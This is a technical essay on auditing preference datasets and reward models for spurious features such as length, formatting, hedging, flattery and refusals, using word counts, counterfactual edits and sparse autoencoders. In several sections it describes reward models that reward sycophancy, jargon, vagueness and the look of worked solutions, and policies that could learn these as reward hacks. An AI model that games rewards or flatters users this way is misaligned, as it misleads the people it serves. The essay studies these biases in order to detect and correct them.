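A chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.01, but the test assumes that ratings are independent, and here each participant rated about 19 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same estimate of the preference rate, 0.524, with a z of 33.2. However, that z tests whether the rate differs from zero, not from the 0.5 expected if participants had no preference. It implies a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the estimate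 only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. The 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%, so the result is compatible with no preference.

The word with the largest increase, *nuanced*, doesn't fit the explanation either. When the high-scoring version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after seeing the data and suggest that participants may have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. The rating experiment in their previous study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts with *delve* in the first sentence.

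### What a preference of 52 to 48 can explain

If the preference is real and exactly as large as measured, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096, under the Bradley–Terry model. In the idealised policy that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each unit of optimization strength k multiplies the odds of a word-rich text by 1.10. At k = 10, the odds are 2.6 times their starting value.

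*Nuanced* became 84 times as frequent. For an advantage of 0.096 to produce this increase, k would have to be about 46, assuming the word alone accounted for the whole advantage. In the experiment, the preferred abstracts differed from the others in many words, so each word's share must have been smaller.

A slight preference could therefore explain why a word doubles in frequency, which takes a k of about 7, but it could not explain the largest increases on its own. Inattentive participants may have diluted the effect, but even if half of the ratings were random, the rest would split about 55 to 45, and *nuanced* would still require a k of 23. Meta's annotators may have had stronger preferences than the participants. Several rounds of training, each starting from the previous model's output, would compound a small preference. Instruction tuning may also have contributed, despite Juzek and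 Ward's argument. Counting these words in the pairs that Meta used would be the direct test, but many companies keep such data private.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) derives another test from the preference explanation. If models learn to overuse certain words during preference training, and the training data are mostly English, then in other languages they should overuse translations or formal near-equivalents of those English words. Finding this pattern would support a common origin in English data, but it wouldn't show whether the overuse came from preference training or from instruction tuning, whose data could also be mostly English.

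### Length

The preference for longer responses varies widely between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that chosen texts in HH-RLHF were longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters (956 versus 940). These averages probably include the shared conversation, since the replies printed in the paper are much shorter. Including it makes the relative difference look smaller but doesn't change the absolute difference. Even so, three words is very little compared with the 20% gap in Chatbot Arena votes. One possible reason is that a single model wrote most of HH-RLHF, whereas Arena's visitors compare different models, some much wordier than others.

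In RewardBench 2, by contrast, responses of more than 300 words are typical of the rejected side in the Focus subset, as are responses much longer than the prompt in the Ties subset. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the Ties result as recovering the known link between length and reward, but in that link the longer response is usually the preferred one. A reward model that had learned to score longer responses higher would lose points on both subsets.

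For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues took the 500 most frequent words in the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, picked out those associated with each quality, and counted the reasons that contained at least one. About 31% of the reasons mentioned verbosity, compared with 49% for correctness and 50% for coherence. The count misses reasons that mention a quality only in rarer words. It also doesn't separate praise from criticism, so complaints about padding and praise for brevity both count as mentions of length. But it indicates that annotators often think about length when they choose, so some of the association between length and the label is probably deliberate.

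### Formatting

Responses with lists tend to win in the Skywork pairs and in Arena votes, but the results are mixed in RewardBench 2. In its Focus subset, bullet points and bold text are typical of rejected responses, with odds ratios of 6.11 and 3.50. In its Factuality subset, markdown headers are typical of chosen responses.

Pooling these subsets could hide both effects, as it did for code blocks in the French votes. For formatting in particular, a single figure for a whole dataset is therefore not very informative, and a policy trained on one dataset may learn a pattern that would be penalised under another.

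### Hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a keyness study of preference labels. The researchers compiled 105 expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". They based both lists on the answers of nine language models and refined them until manual checks showed more than 90% accuracy. They then counted the expressions in four datasets used to train an open reward model, including HH-RLHF and a collection of summary comparisons.

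| Expressions | In chosen texts | In rejected texts | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% | −0.17 |
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | −0.12 |

Expressions of confidence and expressions of uncertainty are both slightly more common in rejected texts, and both differences are statistically significant. Plain statements did best, although Zhou and colleagues had expected annotators to favour confident language. In direct comparisons, texts with expressions of uncertainty won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than confident ones.

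They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty. The counts can't establish this, because they don't account for whether the answers were right. When models in the same study answered multiple-choice questions, only 32% of the answers expressing uncertainty were correct, compared with 53% of those expressing certainty. If the preference data were similar, an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also reject hedged answers more often. The study has no accuracy figures for the preference data, so the size of any bias remains unknown.

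The reward model's scores differed much more than the label counts. Zhou and colleagues gave it a question about a country's capital and had it score only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Unfinished answers are unlike normal training data, so these scores may exaggerate the effect on whole responses. Still, a feature with a log ratio of −0.17 would rank low in most keyness tables, and an auditor shouldn't assume that such a feature has little effect on a reward model's scores.

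### Flattery

Word counts provide much less direct evidence about flattery. A positive tone has a small advantage in Arena votes, and HH-RLHF shows a similar pattern. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the HH-RLHF texts for 19 features, then fitted a regression to the scores of a reward model trained on the dataset. Positive sentiment was among the features that raised the score. However, neither result separates praise for the user from general friendliness.

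Ravuru and Srivastava link the apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2 to earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The link seems weak, because a user who asks for private information doesn't want to be refused, even with an apology.

Sycophancy is hard to detect by counting words partly because it often has no distinctive vocabulary. A list of praise phrases can count *Great question*, but a response that agrees with a user's mistake may contain only ordinary words. "Yes, the meeting was in 1952" is sycophantic if the user suggested 1952 and the real date was 1953. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the response with the prompt and know the right answer. UNMASK's rules can use both texts, but they can't test whether a claim is true.

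### Refusals

Refusals have the strongest association with being chosen of any feature here, but this was measured in the Safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark subset built around safety. Responses there that contain *cannot*, *can't* or *unable* have an odds ratio of 10.2 in favour of being chosen, and those that begin with an apology or refusal have one of 15.6.

Refusals are a weaker signal in HH-RLHF, which mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones. Oprea and Bâra added four simple features, one at a time, to a reward model that already had the text. Accuracy on pairs rose from 72% to 74% with a refusal indicator, the smallest gain of the four, and to 78% with a toxicity score, the largest. The gain from the refusal indicator doesn't show whether annotators preferred refusals or disliked them, and mixing the two kinds of request may have hidden a stronger effect in each.

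Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model, one trained before HH-RLHF was added to its data and one after. With the other tagged features held constant, the first version scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the second scored them 2.09 points higher. The reward for being able to refuse also grew, while the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Most of these changes are what the dataset's creators wanted.

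The apology would be the spurious part, if there is one. An auditor could isolate it by applying McNemar's test to pairs in which both responses refuse a harmful request but only one apologizes. Among requests that are safe to answer, a similar count of pairs in which only one response refuses would show whether annotators also reward unnecessary refusals.

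## Testing whether a feature is spurious and whether a model relies on it

A high keyness score doesn't show whether a feature is spurious, or whether a model trained on the data will rely on it. For example, annotators may have been right to prefer refusals of dangerous requests, and the hedged answers they rejected may have been wrong more often.

Whether a hedge is justified depends on the question being answered. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) lists "credibility through quantified uncertainty" among six possible reward hacks. In its example, a user expects a model's accuracy to be about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what performance to expect. The suspect answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the figure, which nothing in the question supports. An answer of "between 68% and 72%" would also quantify the uncertainty, but it would be better than 70% alone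 because it uses the variation the user gave.

### Criteria for calling a feature spurious

Calling a feature spurious always requires a judgement about what the label is for. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, note that statistics can narrow the question by showing which other variables an association runs through. Deciding whether those variables are a legitimate part of quality requires argument.

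*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) informally describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. It adds that research on causality usually reserves the term for correlations without a direct causal explanation. A feature can be spurious under the first definition but not the second. If annotators choose responses because they contain compliments, the compliments cause the label, but they would stop predicting it if the developer hired annotators who dislike flattery.

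*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) defines two probabilities for sorting features. Necessity is the probability that removing the feature would change the label. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to a text that lacks it would produce the label. Features with low sufficiency count as spurious. According to the paper, this may be too strict because context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

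The distinction between necessity and sufficiency is useful for refusals. Removing the refusal from a good response to a request for a bomb recipe would ruin the response, so the refusal has high necessity. Adding *I cannot help with that* to a response that then gives the recipe would not make it good, so the refusal has low sufficiency. A reward model should therefore use a refusal together with the rest of the response. It should ignore a compliment, which has low necessity and low sufficiency.

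### The steps of a test

1. Read the feature in context, in a sample from both corpora with the labels hidden, and note what it does in each response.
2. Ask whether a response with the feature would still deserve to win if both responses were equally accurate, complete and safe. For a compliment the answer is no. For a hedge it depends on whether the claim is really uncertain.
3. Repeat the count within strata, such as prompt types, length bands, generator pairs and, where possible, pairs whose answers are equally correct.
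4. Edit the feature into responses that lack it and out of responses that have it.
5. Score both versions of each response with a reward model.

Reading, judging and stratifying help decide whether a feature is spurious, while editing and scoring test whether a model relies on it. Even strong associations need a test of reliance, because BERT did not rely on the strongly associated film-review words in UNMASK's sentiment control.

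Stratifying pairs by correctness can separate annotators' response to hedging from their response to accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 discordant pairs, one response hedges and the other doesn't. Only the plain answer is right in 400 pairs, and the hedged answer wins 40 of them. Only the hedged answer is right in another 100, and it wins 90. The answers are equally correct in the remaining 500, and the hedged answer wins 250. Overall, hedged answers win 38% of the time, although annotators are indifferent to hedging when accuracy is equal.

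### An audit with planted artifacts

Spangher and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of the first three steps on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including jokes, news and mathematics. The labels were real-world judgements such as upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions. They wanted to measure how much of people's taste is hard to put into words, and a model that had learned spurious features would have inflated the estimate.

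Their candidate features are mostly criteria that a language model scores, such as whether a joke has a clear reveal. The audit has five stages:

1. Check that the criterion measures something, by dropping any that gives nearly every text the same score and by testing the others on examples of known quality.
2. Find out what in the text the criterion responds to. One test scrambles the word order, which destroys argument and timing but keeps length, vocabulary and punctuation. If the criterion still separates the labels, it is responding to the surface. Another test measures how much of the variance in its scores length and format explain.
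3. Check whether the association survives within strata of a suspected confounder, such as the year of posting.
4. Process both classes of text in the same way, and strip out fixed pieces of text with no content, such as signatures and automated notices.
5. Have a language model decide whether the criterion measures the quality of the work or only how it was collected, selected or presented. A second model settles disagreements.

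Scrambling can't test a plain word count, because shuffling leaves the counts unchanged. It is useful for broader criteria that supposedly measure quality.

To validate the audit, the team added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They then wrote two criteria that detect the mark, one literal and one disguised as "typographic closure after the punchline". The table compares them with two genuine criteria. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen popular joke scores higher than an unpopular one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

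| Criterion | AUC, scrambled text | Variance explained by surface features | AUC, all jokes | AUC within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mark, disguised | 0.51 | 89% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Planted mark, literal | 0.51 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Reveal is present and locatable | 0.49 | 5% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Point survives as a quotable formulation | 0.49 | 3% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The audit detected both planted criteria and flagged none of the 112 genuine ones. Scrambling did not detect the mark because it moved the mark away from the end of the joke.

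The validation is less demanding than it looks, because two of the successful tests were given information about the mark. The surface features included an indicator for it, and the strata separated jokes with the mark from jokes without it. Only a classifier trained on short character sequences detected the mark without such help. The statistical tests flagged only six of the 68 criteria that the team had classed as spurious, so the fifth stage relied on the language model's judgement to identify the rest.

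The mark was also much stronger than most features in preference data. For a feature that is either present or absent, AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two proportions, which gives 0.70 for the mark. The praise phrase in the invented dataset, found in 9% of chosen and 7% of rejected responses, has an AUC of 0.51. The audit flags a criterion if its AUC falls by more than 0.08 within strata, so the praise phrase could never trigger this test. McNemar's test within each stratum is a better choice for features this weak.

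Simple counts can also find features that the classifier misses. Of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, 85 contained an automated notice that the team already knew to be misleading. The notice was not among the classifier's most informative character sequences, but developers had merged only 19% of the changes with it, compared with 86% of the others. Those figures give a G2 of about 190, far above the 23.9 needed with 50,000 candidates.

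Spangher and colleagues treat whether length is spurious as a decision about what the label should measure, not something the audit settles in advance. An auditor should record that decision so that others can challenge it. It can greatly affect a model's measured performance. The AUC of a model trained to predict joke upvotes fell from 0.747 to 0.641 after the team subtracted everything that 58 spurious features could predict linearly. They regard the lower figure as conservative because the subtraction also removes any real quality that correlates with those features.

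### Editing the feature and scoring both versions

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a response and is meant to leave the rest unchanged, so comparing a model's scores for the two versions directly tests whether the model relies on that feature.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses along 15 attributes, including harmlessness, verbosity and assertiveness. The rewrites made the higher-scoring response in a pair worse or the lower-scoring one better, and the study recorded how often the reward model's preference flipped. It calls rewrites that flip the preference counterfactuals and the rest semifactuals. Of three reward models tested on a dataset of harmful requests, the one most sensitive to harmlessness was also the only one trained on that dataset, which suggests that the flip rates reflect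 real differences between the models.

When GPT-4o rewrote replies like "What do you mean?" to make them less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell". In 110 such comparisons, five reward models scored the rude version higher 75%, 56%, 51%, 30% and 15% of the time. Rates near 50% may only mean that the phrase had no consistent effect on the score, but the 75% rate suggests that one model rewards it.

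Whether a feature flips the winner depends on how far apart the two scores were initially. A feature can raise a score considerably without changing the winner, so an audit should record the change in score as well as the flip rate.

He and colleagues object that a fixed list of attributes misses preferences that nobody thought to include. They train a language model to read a pair of responses and propose which features led the reward model to score one higher. They then test whether adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring one reduces its score. For one reward model, 48% of their explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those based on the 15 attributes. More than half of even the best explainer's proposals failed, so there is good reason to score the edits before trusting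 a plausible explanation.

One of their examples involves the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. A reward model gave 4.8 to a worked solution that ended in v = 24 and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3. Both answers were wrong, so the reward model was favouring the appearance of working.

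### The objection that an edit changes more than its target

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

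Their solution is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the review still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of zero. For a response y that has the feature, the estimate is

R(second rewrite of y) − R(first rewrite of y)

where R is the reward. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back. If y lacks the feature, the subtraction goes the other way round. Averaged over the reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

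Reber and colleagues found a much larger effect of length in public reward models when they compared the average rewards of long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. Some of what looks like length bias may therefore come from other properties of long responses.

Double rewriting assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the target. If GPT-4o tidies every response it rewrites, the tidying cancels out, but if it makes responses longer when adding caveats and shorter when removing them, the effect of length remains in the estimate.

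Another reply is to check the edits. He and colleagues had two language models give edits to 50 pairs a rating out of 10 for how well they changed the target and preserved everything else. The averages were between 9.2 and 9.6, but one of the judges had also made the edits. High ratings can also hide changes that matter. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response said confusingly that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. To make it more direct, the editor added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new sentence also made the answer's facts clearer.

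Spangher and colleagues exclude free rewriting from their audit because no one can verify that an edit preserves qualities that haven't been identified. They do allow the removal of fixed, content-free text, and many keywords fit that description. Their objection to rewriting has little force for stock compliments such as *Great question!*, which software can delete without changing any other word. It has much more force for hedges, because deleting *may* from "The symptoms may return" changes what the sentence claims.

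### Five features in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026), Bharadwaj and colleagues combined such edits with human judgements and counts from the training data. They studied length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority vote decided which was better.

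They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three general language models acting as judges, using two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the exaggerated feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, so the models disagreed with people more often than they agreed on these features. Average miscalibration over the five features was 39.4%.

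Structure had the highest skew, at 89.5%, but people liked lists about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below the human rate, but the models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. The language model judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure. The figures were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority vote on those features may be weak evidence of a shared preference. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers cast those votes themselves.

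The vagueness edits also illustrate the objection to rewriting. In the paper's printed example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of eight labelled points. These reward models strongly favour structured answers, so the layout could explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

### What an audit of the labels would miss

The main result is that, on the edited pairs, people slightly disliked the features that a reward model favoured. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

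If a feature is either present or absent and both outcomes are equally common, a correlation of r means that the response with the feature wins (1 + r)/2 of the time. The two correlations then correspond to win rates of 44% and 68%. In 1,000 discordant pairs labelled by people, the response with the feature would win 440 times and lose 560 times. McNemar's statistic would be 14.4, so an auditor would confidently list the feature as typical of rejected responses.

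A forecast of a policy's behaviour based on the human labels would be wrong in direction as well as size. The labels imply a reward of ln(440/560), or −0.24, for the feature, while the reward model's 68%, if treated as a Bradley–Terry probability, implies a reward of +0.75. Suppose the starting model shows the feature in 20% of its responses. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised policy, with an optimization strength k of 5, that share would fall to 7% under the reward implied by the labels but rise to 92% under the one implied by the reward model. These figures treat an average over five different features as one typical feature, so they show only how much the difference in sign could matter.

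The −0.12 comes from people judging edited pairs, whereas an audit would use the training labels, which Skywork's own annotators and sources provided. In the 2,500 Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the correlations for length, sycophancy and vagueness were close to those from the human judgements. Structure and jargon were both associated with winning, jargon only slightly.

Even with the right labels, ranking features by association would have put structure first, although jargon was the bigger problem. Structure was much more strongly associated with the labels, but the reward models' preferences about it mostly matched people's. For jargon, which had little association with the labels, the models' preferences differed from people's in more than half of the edited pairs.

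Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances in the data. Jargon might instead have accompanied real expertise in the training pairs, so that the model learned to reward jargon, and people stopped liking it once the edits separated it from expertise. The models could also have acquired the preference before training on any preference data, or Skywork's annotators may have had different tastes from the people in the experiment. The correlations don't distinguish between these explanations.

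A reward model may rely on a feature with low keyness, so the list of features to edit should include those that auditors suspect for other reasons, even if the labels show no association or a negative one. To help choose these features, the auditor can have a reward model pick a winner in each of the original pairs, substitute its choices for the human labels, and count the discordant pairs again. If responses with jargon win 54% of discordant pairs under the human labels and 70% under the model's choices, jargon is a good candidate for editing. This takes no rewriting, but the result is still an association, because the model may have chosen those responses for other reasons.

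### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding edited examples to the training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, with some extra examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon, and trained the reward models further on this data.

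The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

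Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement in miscalibration is clear only for jargon and vagueness, because the intervals for the other three features include zero.

The method works less well for structure and sycophancy because every added pair is a discordant pair in which the response with the feature is rejected. Training on such pairs teaches a model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. The reward models already favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so the penalty moved them further from human preferences. An auditor should therefore measure human preferences on edited pairs before deciding which features to penalise. The researchers also combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness,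 the three features with too high a skew. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

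## Predicting from a model's features what training will teach

An auditor has to suspect jargon before editing it into a response, and jargon had little association with the labels in the Skywork pairs. Concept-level prediction forecasts, before training, which features or behaviours a model will pick up from a dataset, without the auditor having to suspect any of them first. It runs the responses through a neural network and compares how the network represents the chosen and rejected ones.

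### From two responses to a few features

A language model represents each token as a series of vectors (long lists of numbers) called activations as it processes a text. An embedding model returns one vector for the whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Subtracting the rejected response's vector from the chosen response's vector cancels much of what the two responses share, such as the topic, and leaves a vector that represents how they differ.

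The individual numbers in that vector mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the vector as a few features, which are often interpretable. For an input vector x, a common version computes

z = TopK[W(x − b)] and x̂ = Vz + b

Here z is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the vector b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the network has to rebuild each vector from only K features. It can do this well only if each feature captures something that recurs in the data.

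Suppose feature 7 means "apologises" and feature 12 means "gives numbered steps". If a pair has z₇ = 0.8, z₁₂ = −0.5 and zeros elsewhere, the chosen response apologises more and the rejected one has more numbered steps.

An auditor can use learned features to explain the existing labels or to predict how training will change a model's output. The simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues applies to learned features as well as to words, so there is the same theoretical reason to expect predictions from either to work.

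### Explaining the labels with 32 features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used learned features to explain the labels in seven preference datasets. Their method, WIMHF, has three steps:

1. Embed both responses, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
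2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it what distinguishes the two responses. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The feature stays in the analysis only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the feature, with the difference in word count as a control.

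The third step is almost the same as the length-controlled regression that an auditor can run on differences in word counts. WIMHF is in effect a keyness analysis that uses learned features instead of words. It also tests far fewer candidates, so weaker associations can pass. A Bonferroni correction requires a G2 of about 10 for 32 features, compared with 23.9 for 50,000 words and phrases.

The drawback is that a feature's meaning depends on its description, whereas anyone can search the responses for a word. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the test in step 2, and the mean correlation between descriptions and feature values was only 0.33. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. The features seem fairly stable, since changing the embedding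 model or the random seed gave similar descriptions for HH-RLHF.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they also show which preferences a dataset can measure. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, participants were asked to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the responses, which differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each prompt, and these differ more in content. If paired responses never differ in some respect, neither keyness nor WIMHF can detect a preference about it.

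### How much of the signal the features capture

Movva and colleagues compared the 32 features with two predictors that are harder to interpret: a regression on the full embedding difference, which has 1,536 numbers, and a reward model they trained from Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows each predictor's AUC on five of the datasets. The last column divides the features' gain over chance (0.5) by the reward model's gain.

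| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The shares average 67%, or 84% when calculated against the full embedding, so the autoencoder loses little of what the embedding contains. On HH-RLHF, most of the loss occurs in the embedding. Adding terms that combine the prompt and response raised the embedding's AUC on that dataset from 0.647 to 0.674, so some of the missing information concerns how a response fits its prompt.

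These figures apply only to subjective conversations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

### Opposite preferences in different communities

Each autoencoder has its own features, so Movva and colleagues compared datasets by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Whether a feature helped or hurt a response often depended on the dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and in Arena votes but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

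The datasets conflicted most on refusals. In HH-RLHF, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. In Arena votes, refusing had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so an audit of a mixture should also stratify by source dataset.

Some features are easy to misinterpret without reading examples. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as left-leaning or centrist. They probably disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability rather than the topic itself. For example, when one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability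 even when the user asks about it. Movva and colleagues flag this as a risk of reward hacking, but they did not train a policy to test whether it happens.

They tested whether the refusal feature could guide repairs to the dataset. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the feature was strongest, typically a refusal paired with an unsafe answer, and swapped the chosen and rejected labels. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%, with no clear decline on the other parts of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the feature identified pairs that affect what a reward model learns. It doesn't show whether a policy trained against the repaired reward model would also be safer.

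### Autoencoders inside reward models

An autoencoder can also be part of the reward model, which makes it possible to read reliance directly from the model's weights. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on web text and attached it halfway up a Llama 3 model. They discarded the layers above it and trained the layers below on Skywork's preference pairs. The reward is then a weighted sum of features:

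r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Anyone can see how much each active feature adds to a response's score, and changing a weight changes the model's preference. But the weights describe only this reward model, and another trained on the same pairs may rely on different features.

The labels can also be misleading. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as technical or analytical content, such as calculations and programming. Zhang and colleagues print three texts for this feature. Two end with an answer in a typeset box, and the third ends by praising a program's design. The feature could equally represent boxed answers or concluding sentences. The difference matters for an audit because rewarding boxed answers means rewarding a surface cue.

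*SparseRM* (2025) describes a lightweight preference model built on selected autoencoder features. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, its ten most prominent features included one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another labelled "Negation or disagreement". The second is ambiguous in the same way as *never* in MNLI, because disagreeing may be what makes an answer right or may only be common in right answers. *SAFER* (2025) uses an autoencoder to find safety features in an existing reward model, then tests them by corrupting and cleaning the preference data, which provides evidence that a feature's description alone can't.

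Learned features sometimes mostly capture differences that a word count would also show. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 2,000 solutions written during reinforcement learning, half with high rewards and half with low ones. They trained an autoencoder on a model's activations for these texts, and the features they selected to distinguish the two groups separated them cleanly. But a classifier using only words and short phrases also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, so much of the difference was whether the solution was complete.

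An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on general text did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute the clean separation largely to training their autoencoder and selecting its features on the same texts they used to measure the separation. The study is small, with single runs and no preference pairs, but it gives a good reason to run the word count first.

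### How Goodfire forecasts a training run

WIMHF explains labels that already exist. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, go further and forecast how a model's output will change. Their paper describes the research behind Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. The main dataset is Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, and the main model is Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO in which a model learns from example answers. The forecast has five steps:

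1. Run both responses in every pair through the model, with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features attached to one layer.
2. Merge features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups, because an autoencoder this large can split one concept into many narrow features.
3. Count a feature as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. Score it +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, then average the scores over each group.
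4. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters by which features are active in either response.
5. Find clusters in which a group of features favours the chosen side more, or less, than it does in the rest of the dataset. Keep the results that have the same direction in both halves of the data.

The third step counts discordant pairs. For a single feature, the average score over N pairs is (C − R)/N, the same difference in proportions that was 0.02 for the praise phrase. Up to this point, the forecast differs from a word audit mainly in counting the model's features instead of words.

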